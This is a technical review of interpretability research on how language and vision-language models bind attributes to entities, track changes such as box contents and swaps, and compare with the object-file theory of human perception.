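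One question was who came after Alice. The model could answer by attending to tokens that carry the information "the previous character is Alice", which should lead it to Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. They copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the first. Those sentences contain the same words in both lists, so the copied activations differ from the originals only because of the earlier text. The model's answer shifted toward "David". Copying the keys had a larger effect than copying the values, as we would expect if attention uses the previous character to find the right sentence.

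The researchers also asked the model whether any neighboring characters had opposite traits. Patching would not work well for this question, because activations from a list with a conflict might already contain the conclusion that there is one. Instead, the researchers grouped the model's activations at trait words by the previous character's trait and averaged each group. This gave them a vector for "the previous character is uncool" and another for "the previous character is tall". They added a tenth of the difference between the two at the word "cool" in Bob's sentence. The model became more likely to report a conflict, and adding the opposite vector made it less likely.

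The model reported a conflict only after a change to the input of the small network that processes each position separately. Changing the keys and values did not have this effect. The comparison therefore seems to happen at Bob's trait word, where the model has both traits. This is the best evidence in the study that a model can use information about two characters together when it holds both at one token.

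The results were different when the question was about one character. The researchers gave the model a list where Alice was funny and nobody was tall, copied in activations from a list where Alice was tall, and asked whether anyone was tall. Copying the activations at Alice's tokens pushed the model toward "yes", but copying those at Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though a probe can decode Alice's trait from them.

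The model was also asked to name the tall character. In a second list, Alice and Carol had traded traits. Copying the tokens of Alice and Carol from that list changed the answer from Alice to Carol, while copying those of Bob and David, who came after them, did not. In a further test, changing the prior-entity representation had no effect when the model recited the whole list.

In these retrieval tests, Alice's own tokens still held her original trait whenever the researchers changed Bob's, so the model could answer without the copy. The results show that the model does not use the copy when the original is available, but it might still be able to use it when the original is not. Blocking attention to Alice's sentence could test this.

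Bogdan and Lindsey warn about anthropomorphism but compare the pattern to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. The comparison is limited because the model can report Alice's trait from her own tokens.

### Two people and one food

Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that take away the option of storing each fact at a different noun:

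> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

A transformer processes "Alice prepares" before it reaches "food", so the vectors at those words can't record what Alice prepares. The model can store that fact, and the fact that Bob consumes food, only at "food" or later. The test used 100 variations, each with four unfinished answers, such as "Alice is the one who prepares". The model had to supply the right object as its next word, so guessing between the two objects would give 50% accuracy.

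A model can do much better than that with only one binding at each object. Suppose it connects "food" and "drinks" only to the nearest person and verb, and guesses when it has nothing stored:

| Question | Right answer | Stored? | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Bob consume? | food | yes | 100% |
| What does Alice consume? | drinks | yes | 100% |
| What does Alice prepare? | food | no | 50% |
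| What does Bob prepare? | drinks | no | 50% |

The average is 75%, so a score up to that level is not evidence that a model stored both bindings.

Models did poorly overall, though the newest ones in the study did better.

| Model | Performance on the shared-object sentences |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Barely above chance |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Often wrong |
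| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Worse than Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Worse than Gemini 3 Pro |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | Most consistently right |

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 also struggled. There don't seem to be published results on these sentences for later models.

Two control conditions help to explain the errors. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", so they had no trouble with the words or the questions. Models also did much better than on the original sentences when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". The object is still shared, but the model can now record what Alice does with the food at "Alice" and what Bob does with it at "Bob".

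Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the difficulty comes from having to store and retrieve two bindings at one token. The controls support this, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that models may have seen too few sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" to learn the grammar. People seldom write such sentences, whereas "prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob" is ordinary English. The researchers looked only at the models' answers on this task, so they couldn't tell whether the second binding was missing from the activations or present but unused.

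### How one vector could hold two bindings

To represent at "food" that Alice prepares it and Bob consumes it, a model needs vectors for combinations, such as one for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes". Adding separate vectors for Alice, preparing, Bob and consuming would give the same total if Bob prepared the food and Alice consumed it.

*Attention as Binding* (2025) describes the residual stream roughly as a sum of bound pairs that later computations can separate. The pairs are easiest to separate when their vectors are nearly perpendicular, because a query for one pair then picks up almost nothing of the others. In real models the vectors overlap, and one attention head often serves several functions, so the pairs interfere with each other. A second binding could therefore be stored at "food" and still be hard to retrieve cleanly.

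Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro may have learned to use vectors for combinations. Bogdan and Lindsey also suggest that these models could assign "Alice" and "prepares" to one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" to another. Or the models could store one binding at "food" and the other at the full stop, so neither token would have to hold both. They might also use elimination. A model that has stored only that Alice consumes drinks could infer that she prepares food, since there are only two options. We can't tell which of these methods the models use from their correct answers alone.

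Models in this test had to answer immediately. A model that can reason in writing can make the task easier by restating the facts in separate sentences. Each fact then gets its own tokens, as in the control condition that was easy for most models.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Other studies have found information in a model's activations that its answers do not reflect. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe of the final layer identified the correct value on 74% of the trials the model got wrong, which is 37 times the rate expected by chance.

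*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains that a model can answer wrongly without losing the information between the final layer and the answer. Suppose the right answer is either A or B, and a model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always answers A because A's score is always higher, but anyone who sees B's score can tell which answer is right.

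Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. Patching the tokens at the objects changed the model's answer in the middle layers, where probes could recover little about the count from those tokens, but not in the final layer, where probes could read it. So when Bogdan and Lindsey's probe can barely read a character from several descriptions back, we can't conclude that the model doesn't use that character at that token.

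Their evidence about the previous character is stronger because they both read the information and changed it. It shows that the model uses this information for some purposes but not others. A person with an object file for Alice should be able to use her height to compare her with Bob, to say whether anyone is tall, and to name the tall person. The copy of Alice's trait at Bob's tokens seems to serve only the comparison. It resembles an entry in Bob's file about the person before him more than a file for Alice that is open alongside his.

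Language models seem to have some information that they can use more freely. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by Anthropic, identified it by measuring how a small change in a model's activations affects, on average over many texts, the words the model is likely to produce. Activation directions strongly linked to particular words mattered both for what the model wrote and for reasoning it did not write out.

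*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment from that study in which Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered "French", but it could still continue the passage in Spanish. Claude evidently used separate information to answer the question and to continue the text.

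The prior-entity representation may also lie outside this more widely available set. Researchers could test this by checking whether "the previous character is tall" is among the directions that Anthropic's method picks out, and whether it moves there when a question calls for it. Claude does something similar with line length. It tracks the length automatically to predict line breaks, but according to Dehaene and Naccache, the count enters the more widely available set only when a task explicitly requires it.

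## What models do when an entity changes

In nearly all the texts so far, nothing about the people or boxes changed. But object-file theory also says that people keep an object's file and update it as the object changes. A language model could do something similar by recording each change at a later word, or it could work out the current state only when answering a question.

### The boxes task

Much of the evidence comes from a task that Kim and Schuster introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). Each text describes which everyday objects are in seven boxes, followed by up to 12 changes. Each change puts an object into a box, removes one or moves one to another box. The model has to complete a prompt such as "Box 3 contains", and an answer is correct only if it lists exactly the right objects. Kim and Schuster asked about all seven boxes at the start and after each change,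 which comes to 91 questions for a text with 12 changes.

Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task after finding a flaw in earlier evidence. In a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, models read about beakers of colored liquid, and a probe recovered the right state about 75% of the time. But in 88% of the cases, the beaker either still had its original contents or was empty, and an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" reveals the answer, so no tracking is needed. On the remaining cases, the probe was right 3% of the time. Kim and Schuster therefore included no instruction that empties a box, and they reported accuracy separately by how many times a box had changed.

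Flan-T5 and GPT-3 mostly repeated a box's original contents, even after those contents had changed. GPT-3.5 did better. After seven changes to a box, its text-davinci-003 version still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on code as well as text, and Kim and Schuster suspected that the code made the difference, since writing correct code requires tracking what each variable currently holds.

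In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this idea on pairs of open models that differed only in whether they had extra training on code. The extra code clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model, but made little difference to smaller Llama and Gemma models. Extra training on mathematics did not help consistently. Llama-7B correctly identified the contents of 98% of the boxes that had not changed, but only 4% of those that had. Arithmetic training raised its score on changed boxes only to 6%. The best model in the study, CodeLlama-70B-Instruct, scored 65% on changed boxes.

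Later models did better. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B got 91% right after one change and 57% after seven in tests by Tang and colleagues.

### The search for an up-to-date record

To test whether the models keep a record of all the boxes, Tang and colleagues applied their probes to the last word of the prompt. In CodeLlama-13B, probes that predicted which box held each object were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Probes could also identify which objects the text had mentioned. So the last word carried information about the other objects, but mostly not about which boxes they were in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

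The two scores are not directly comparable, because one kind of probe chooses among eight answers and the other between two. Most objects in a text are outside any given box, so a yes/no probe can score well by usually answering "no". Two further measures avoid this problem. The probes for the queried box found 63% of the objects that were in it, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually in it. These figures are less impressive than 90%, but much better than the results from earlier in the text.

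If a model updates its record of Box 1 when it reads "Put the watch into Box 1", a probe at the "1" in that sentence should be able to read the box's new contents. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes found 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 51% and 15%. Neither model seems to store a clear list of a box's contents, even at the sentence that changes them.

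Both models seem to gather all the sentences relevant to a box at once instead of applying the updates in order. If a model identified the relevant box and then applied the updates in order, it could work out the original contents in one layer, the contents after the first change in a later layer, and so on. The box's earlier contents should then be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but in both models the two became readable in about the same layers.

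These probes could miss a record spread across several places. After "Move the apple from Box A to Box C", the latest sentence about the apple gives its current location. A model that could find the latest sentence about each object would not need a summary of the boxes, so no single word would have to contain one.

### Adding an object and taking one away

Suppose Box 1 holds a peach and the text continues with "Put the watch into Box 1". Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads that make CodeLlama-13B answer "peach" and those that make it answer "watch". Both sets do the same four jobs as the retrieval circuit for boxes that never change. The two sets shared some of the heads that carry an object's place to the last word and fetch the object. The heads that collect information earlier were mostly different, though those at the first step were largely interchangeable. Both circuits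 also used the same directions in the activations to pass on an object's place. "Put the watch into Box 1" therefore works much like "the watch is in Box 1", adding a second binding without changing the first.

CodeLlama-13B had trouble combining the two bindings. Its first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but its complete list was right only 19% of the time. It usually named the objects from the original description or those from the "put" sentence, and rarely both. If the model had a single file for the box that listed both the peach and the watch, we would expect it to retrieve them together.

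Removal is a different problem because the text still says "the jar is in Box 2" after someone removes the jar. The vectors that bind the jar to the box also remain, but the model must not answer "jar" when asked what the box contains. Tang and colleagues measured how a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" affects the score of each possible answer. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, perhaps because it showed that the answer would be one of them. The jar's score rose least, so the jar fell in the ranking. A removed object also fell, though not as far, when the question was about a box that had never held it.

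This suggested that the model suppresses the jar as an answer in general, not only for Box 2. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes to read whether an object was in a box, absent or removed. In the "remove" sentence, the probes could detect at both "jar" and "2" that the jar had left Box 2. Erasing this information at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at "2" did not. So the model relies on the signal at the object word, which they call a remove tag. In a "put" sentence, erasing the corresponding signal had the most effect at the box number.

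When a sentence moves an object to a new box, the model puts a remove tag on the object and a mark for its presence at the new box's number. If the tag suppressed the object everywhere, it would also suppress it in the new box, so the mark presumably has to outweigh the tag.

Oddly, the model relies more on the tag on the object than on the signal at the box number, which would be more precise. Perhaps it learned to rely on the tag because the tag stayed fairly steady as the text went on, while the signal at the box number became harder to read. Code training doesn't seem to be responsible, since Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which Tang and colleagues count as models without code training, also suppressed objects that had left other boxes.

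### Three failures that the tag predicts

In the original boxes task, a tag that ignores boxes costs nothing. Each text has only one object of each kind, so an object that has left its box is nowhere else. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts of each of three new kinds, in which the tag should lead to a wrong answer:

- *The box never held the object.* The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
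- *Two boxes hold identical objects.* There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text says to remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
- *The object comes back.* The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and then to put it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out.

| Kind of text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
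|---|---|---|
| The box never held the object | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold identical objects | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | 62% | 1% |

The hat is the least convincing case. A person who knows the hat is in Box 3 might assume the writer meant that box and remove the hat from it. The pills are a fairer test, and they resemble the two identical flowers that object files are meant to keep apart. A record of the particular pill in Box 0 would let a model remove that pill and keep the other, but a tag on the word "pill" can't separate them. Still, Llama-3.1-70B avoided the error in most of these texts, so it must have some way to take the box into account. Tang and colleagues also found signs of a box-specific mechanism in other models, though it was weaker than the general tag.

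Contrary to the prediction, Llama-3.1-70B almost always listed the peach that had been removed and then put back. In this model, a later "put" evidently overrides an earlier "remove".

Erasing the tag repaired many of the errors. In texts where CodeLlama-13B had wrongly left the object out, erasing the tag in the best single layer restored it in 66% of cases for the hat, 73% for the pill and 24% for the peach. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 59% for the hat and 74% for the pill, and it made too few errors with the peach for a meaningful figure. Tang and colleagues suggest that errors with the peach are harder to repair because the model has to put two events in the right order, which erasing a tag can't do.

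### A swap that waits for the question

A sentence can swap the contents of two boxes without naming any object. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R. The last sentence to mention the sock still places it in Box S, so a model that relied on that sentence would get the sock's location wrong.

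The model could rewrite the scene as soon as it reads the swap, so that Box R goes with the sock and Box S with the rabbit. Oh and Demberg call this a global state update, and it is what the strict version of object-file theory predicts. Alternatively, the model could leave the original bindings as they are and apply the swap only when it retrieves an answer. Say that the boxes and their objects have the binding IDs 0, 1 and 2 in order of mention. A swap of pairs *i* and *j* then changes which number the model looks for:

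> ρ(*k*) = *j* if *k* = *i*
>
> ρ(*k*) = *i* if *k* = *j*
>
> ρ(*k*) = *k* for any other pair

After the swap of R and S, a question about Box R starts with the number 0. The rule changes this to 1, the sock's number, so the answer is the sock. A question about Box T starts with 2, which the rule leaves unchanged, so the answer is the toy. Similarly, the attendant in the earlier cloakroom example would leave both coats on their pegs and note that two customers had traded tickets.

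Patching supported the second account. In Gemma2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its original sentence to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes got there through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had rebuilt the scene after the swap, information about the sock should have reached the answer through a new record for Box R.

Oh and Demberg also compared patching at the full stop after the swap with patching at the colon just before the answer. Patching at the colon had a stronger effect, but this proves little, because the model produces its answer from that position and all the relevant information has to reach it. The result at the full stop is more informative, because patching there mainly affected the answer about one box, whereas replacing a complete record of the new scene should have affected the answers about all of them.

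Each model needed only a small fraction of its attention heads to choose the right object most of the time. With only 38 of its 672 heads working normally, Gemma2-9B was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the whole model. With random sets of 38 heads, it scored 34%, about chance for three objects. Gemma3-12B scored 91% with 83 of its 768 heads, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 84% with 40 of its 1,024. Llama-3.2-3B scored only 71% with all its heads, but did as well with 42 of them.

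One group of heads in Gemma2-9B appears to do the redirecting. Oh and Demberg copied these heads' attention pattern from a text whose answer was the first object in its list. This raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.8. In a control, they copied the pattern from a text with the same arrangement but different objects, and the score of the new object rose by only 0.3. The heads therefore pass on the object's location rather than the object itself. Changing the binding ID that guided the heads' attention also shifted it to another pair, and changing the IDs at the original words to match largely canceled the shift. This cancellation did not occur in the Llama models, which may use the IDs differently.

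The circuit results all come from texts with a single swap. Longer chains of swaps are harder to handle at retrieval. Suppose the text next says to swap Boxes S and T, so Box T now holds the rabbit. To find what Box T holds, the model has to start with T's number, 2, and apply the later swap first, which gives 1. The earlier swap then turns 1 into 0, the rabbit's number. Applying the swaps in text order would give 2 and then 1, and the model would wrongly answer "sock". So a model that applies the swaps only when it reaches the question has to work backward, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Long chains need many such steps, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

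### Models that learn to combine changes

Transformers can learn to track the results of a long chain of changes without a question to prompt them. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to output the current arrangement after every step.

According to Li and colleagues, the models combined neighboring steps into larger ones. The following example uses three boxes and four swaps:

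| Steps | Combined effect |
|---|---|
| Swap A and B, then B and C | A's object goes to C, B's to A, and C's to B |
| Swap A and B, then A and C | A's object goes to B, B's to C, and C's to A |
| All four swaps | Every object is back where it started |

A model can work out the first two rows at the same time, because neither depends on the other, and then combine them. If each layer doubles the number of steps combined, seven layers are enough for 128 steps. The experiments fit this pattern. With each further layer, probes could read the correct arrangement for sequences roughly twice as long, and the model stopped depending on a correspondingly longer stretch of early text.

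Some models also used a shortcut. In the early layers, they computed whether the sequence amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible arrangements. They then combined steps to find the right one among the rest. Models with this shortcut generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model processed the rearrangements one by one.

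These models come closest to the updating in object-file theory, since an up-to-date arrangement is available at every step. But they keep the list of steps and compute a new record from it each time, rather than revising one record. For example, the model gets the arrangement after step 8 by combining blocks of steps, not by changing the arrangement after step 7.

### Why the two tasks differ

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had less need to build up a state because the input sentences name the objects involved. Given sentences like "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", a model can often answer by collecting the right words. The models in Li and colleagues' experiments had no such words to copy, because the current arrangement depends on all the steps together.

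*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes this difference more precise. It ranks changes in a program by how hard they are to track:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| A value that never changes | x is 4 |
| A new value that replaces the old one | x is 4, and later x is 2 |
| A new value that depends on the old one | add 5 to x |
| An exchange between variables | swap x and y |

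Replacing a variable's value is easier to track than swapping the values of two variables. After a replacement, only the latest assignment matters, but the result of a swap depends on what each variable held before, which may depend on earlier swaps. Most changes in the boxes task are of the easier kind, because the latest sentence about an object is usually enough to determine where it is. Kim and Schuster also tested a variant with sentences such as "Move contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which name no objects. On this variant, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped quickly toward their baseline for guessing as the number of changes grew. A T5 model that they trained on the variant made almost all its mistakes in texts with such sentences.

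The 2026 benchmark, StateBench, derives all four kinds of problem from the same sequences, so the number of variables and the positions of the changes are the same in each. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on the first two kinds even in long texts. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance in texts of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Current models can therefore follow far more replacements than the older models in the boxes task could, but they still have difficulty with long chains in which each change depends on earlier ones.

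Training also affects whether models learn to track changes. Li and colleagues gave their models the correct arrangement after every step, whereas ordinary text rarely describes a whole scene after each event. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) tested how much seeing the current state matters by training Qwen3-0.6B on records of Python sessions with 64 commands that rearranged five items. It found that transformers need to see the state often to learn such tracking. Training mainly on ordinary text may do little to teach a model to track every box when a question might concern only one.

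Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same method for situations in natural language. Oh and Demberg's texts describe swaps in natural language, but each has only one swap, so the model has no swaps to combine. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, and none of them shows what a large model does with a long chain of swaps in a story.

### Recomputing a state and keeping one

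*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) observes that transformers can often turn state tracking into retrieval, because they can access all of their earlier input. One could call this an object file, since the record of a thing need not be a snapshot of its present state. Heim's file cards keep their old entries, and Caulfield and colleagues' object files keep features from the recent past. On this view, the file contains the original binding and the later changes, and the model computes the current state when it uses the file.

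People can work this way too. Kim and Schuster doubt that people could keep the contents of all seven boxes in mind, but they themselves had no trouble with the task when they could reread the text. A person who rereads the text to answer each question doesn't need seven up-to-date files either, and we wouldn't conclude from this that the person has no object files.

However, object-file theory claims that people do more than find the right answer. The preview benefit suggests that they keep a letter bound to its frame as the frame moves, before they know which frame will matter. In Oh and Demberg's experiments, the model does nothing comparable with the sock. The sock's binding ID stays the same because the model leaves the original word unchanged, not because it tracks the sock to its new box, so a file could persist here only in a weak sense.

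Recomputing also doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are consistent. If a model updates one record after the swap of Boxes R and S and gets the update wrong, it should make matching mistakes about both boxes, such as leaving the rabbit in R and the sock in S. A model that works out each answer separately could get one right and the other wrong, and so place the sock in both boxes. Researchers could look for this difference in a model's answers, without access to its activations.

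The remove tag fails because it is attached to a kind of object instead of a particular one. A model could make the same mistake while updating a record at every sentence, so the failure is separate from the question of when models update. It does not settle the case against object files. The rule for swaps works at retrieval and still distinguishes one box from another, so recomputing is compatible with having an index for each thing, and even with consulting it reliably. Recomputing is an alternative to the part of the theory that says people revise a thing's record as the thing changes.

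The best test would be a story in which later events depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, someone might tip whatever is in Box C into Box A and then lock the box that contains the key. A model that keeps a running record could work out which box is locked as it reads. A model without one would have to wait for the question and then trace both sentences back through the text. Tang and colleagues' texts name every object that moves, so a model has little need to keep a running record.

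## Binding in models that look at pictures

So far, this report has mostly compared text models with people who look at shapes. Vision-language models take pictures as well as text, so researchers can show them the displays that psychologists show to people. In a typical model, an image encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A language model then processes these vectors along with the words of the question. A red square and a blue circle occupy different patches, so their features start out in separate vectors, much as the facts about Alice and Bob do in a text. Even so, the vision-language models of 2024 did badly on some very simple pictures.

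### Search, counting and description

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on three tasks. In the first, the models had to say whether a picture contained a particular target among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, neither color nor shape alone was enough to identify it, and the models were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. Similarly, people find a uniquely colored target quickly however crowded the display is, but take longer with each added item when the target is defined by a combination of features. They make many mistakes with such targets if they have to answer too fast to check the items one by one.

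In the second task, the models counted up to 20 objects. They were accurate up to about five, which is close to the number people can count at a glance, and much worse from six onward. They did best when every object had its own color and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. But swapping features among ten red circles still leaves ten red circles, so the errors on identical objects can't be illusory conjunctions. They look more like a failure to keep identical things apart, which is the function of an index. Four models that generate pictures (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, Parti and Muse) had similar trouble producing the requested number of animals or foods.

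The third task was to describe every object in a scene of 8 to 15 objects. To measure how easily a model could miscombine their features, Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets". A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up these features might report a yellow X. If no two objects are identical, we can count the triplets by taking each object in turn:

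> triplets = sum over all objects of (other objects with the same color) × (other objects with the same shape)

In the example, the green triangle contributes 1 × 1 and the other two objects contribute nothing, so the scene has one triplet. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects.

The measure captures how much the objects share features, which is not quite the same as how many illusory conjunctions are possible. A red square and a blue circle, the standard example of objects whose features could be wrongly combined, form no triplet. Adding a yellow X to the three objects above raises the number of triplets to four, but the picture then contains every combination that a model could report by mistake. The error score also counted any difference between the model's description and the correct one, including missing objects. The results therefore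 show that shared features made scenes harder to describe, but not how many of the errors were illusory conjunctions.

### How later models do

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, gave newer models a similar search task, in which the target was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The table shows the results for the largest displays, which had 32 letters. Half of these displays contained the target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

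| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering immediately | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Each figure comes from only 50 pictures, but the best models of early 2026 had clearly overcome the limit that stopped GPT-4o.

A model can fail at a search that requires binding without making any illusory conjunctions. In an illusory conjunction, the model would join the color of a red L to the shape of a black T and report a red T that was not there. Wick found that this almost never happened. Nearly all the errors were misses, in which the model answered "no" although the picture contained the target. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) also notes that simpler models tend to answer "no" by default in search tasks.

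Wick also compared the models' effort with people's, using the number of tokens a model wrote while reasoning in place of response time. When the target had a unique color, token counts hardly changed as displays grew. When the target was defined by a combination of features and was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens for each added letter. Human response times follow the same broad pattern, but they rose 2.8 times as steeply when the target was absent as when it was present, because people have to check more of the display to rule it out. GPT-5.5's token count rose less steeply when the target was absent. Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote about five tokens and was almost always right.

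In a counting test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave the right number 97% and 99% of the time. But the pictures contained at most four targets, so the test did not cover the range in which the older models had failed.

### What the image encoder represents

Before a model can bind the features of an object, it has to work out which parts of the picture belong to that object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to take two patches from a photograph and predict whether they came from the same object. The most successful probe combined the patches' vectors, **x** and **y**, as follows:

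> probability of same object = σ(**x**ᵀ*W***y** + *b*)

*W* is a table of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. In effect, the probe multiplies numbers from one vector by numbers from the other, much as an attention head does when it compares a query with a key. A probe that could only add up the two vectors did considerably worse. The results also depended on how the encoder had learned to process images:

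| Encoder | Training task | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Produce matching outputs for different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. All four encoders are large vision transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't explain why DINOv2 groups patches so much better than MAE.

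Li and colleagues also gave DINOv2-Large a picture that included two identical cars. The model's middle layers distinguished the cars, but its later layers increasingly represented their patches as parts of the same object. At about the same depth, the patches lost precise information about their positions. By the end, the encoder grouped patches more by kind of object than by individual object, a distinction that object files are supposed to preserve.

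The encoder seems to use this grouping. When Li and colleagues shuffled the part of the vectors that the probe reads, the score of a program that uses the vectors to outline individual objects fell from 35% to 28%. Replacing that part with its average across each object's patches raised the score to 37%. This interpretation assumes that the probe separates grouping from other information, and Li and colleagues say they have not shown that binding causes better performance.

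A model could represent which patches form one object without representing that the object is a blue circle. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models encode which features go together. Each picture contained 18 of the 64 possible combinations of eight colors and eight shapes, and they used probes to identify which ones. The patch vectors of the encoder DINOv2-Large removed 92% of the uncertainty about which combinations were present, but the single vector it produces to summarize the whole picture removed only 49%. Summarizing many objects in one vector evidently loses much of that information.

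Vision-language models usually pass all the patch vectors to the language model, not just the summary. If their encoders resemble DINOv2-Large in this respect, many binding errors must arise later, when the language model retrieves an object's features.

### Locations as indexes

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) traced this retrieval in Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave the model a picture of several colored shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the remaining one. At the caption's final token, activations in layers 19 and 20 mainly reflected where that object was. A few layers later, they reflected its color and shape. The model therefore seemed to find the object's location first and then use it to look up the features.

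To test this, the researchers used pictures of two objects and an unfinished caption that described only the first. Suppose a red square is on the left, a blue circle is on the right, and the caption so far is "This is an image with a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue". The researchers then ran the model on a picture with the objects swapped and copied the output of individual attention heads at the last token into the original run. If a head passes on the color of the object not yet described, copying its output should change nothing, because that object is the blue circle in both runs. If the head passes on the object's location, the copied output should point to the left, where the original picture has the red square, and push the answer toward "red". Heads in layers 18 to 21 had this effect. The researchers call the location signal a position ID, by analogy with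 the binding IDs in text. In a similar experiment, they found the heads that use the position ID to fetch the object's features, mostly in layers 21 to 27.

They also exchanged the position IDs of two objects in four-object pictures. To do this, they added the average difference between the two places to the attention keys at one object's patches and subtracted it from the keys at the other's. When they asked for the color of one of the two shapes, the model gave the other's color 93% to 99% of the time. The averages came from many pictures, so the exchange worked regardless of which objects were in the two places.

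Position IDs were weaker in pictures whose objects shared colors and shapes, and this accounted for some of the model's errors. The researchers replaced the activations at the last token, in layer 18, with the average from pictures of distinctive objects in which the missing object was in the same place:

| Size of grid | Distinctive objects | Shared features | Shared features, after the replacement |
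|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the accuracy lost to shared features. It supplied only a better location, so the patches must still have held the right color and shape in the cases it repaired. The experiment doesn't explain the other half of the loss, or why shared features weaken the location signal.

Assouel and colleagues compare position IDs to Pylyshyn's visual indexes. Both can pick out an object without describing its color or shape, but a position ID does describe where the object is. Since nothing moves in these pictures, the experiments don't show whether a position ID is an index that belongs to an object or a label for a location. Two video frames in which the red square on the left and the blue circle on the right trade places would show which it is. Pylyshyn's index should stay with the square,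 while a label for the left side should end up on the circle.

### Why reused features interfere

The difficulty with objects that share features may be a side effect of a useful way of representing them. Suppose a system needs to represent eight colors and eight shapes. It could use a conjunctive code, with a separate representation for each of the 64 combinations, or a compositional code, which combines 16 representations, one for each color and each shape. Adding eight textures raises these totals to 512 and 24. A compositional code also lets the system represent combinations it has not encountered before and apply what it has learned about red things to a new red thing. But it represents a red square and a red circle similarly, so the system can confuse them.

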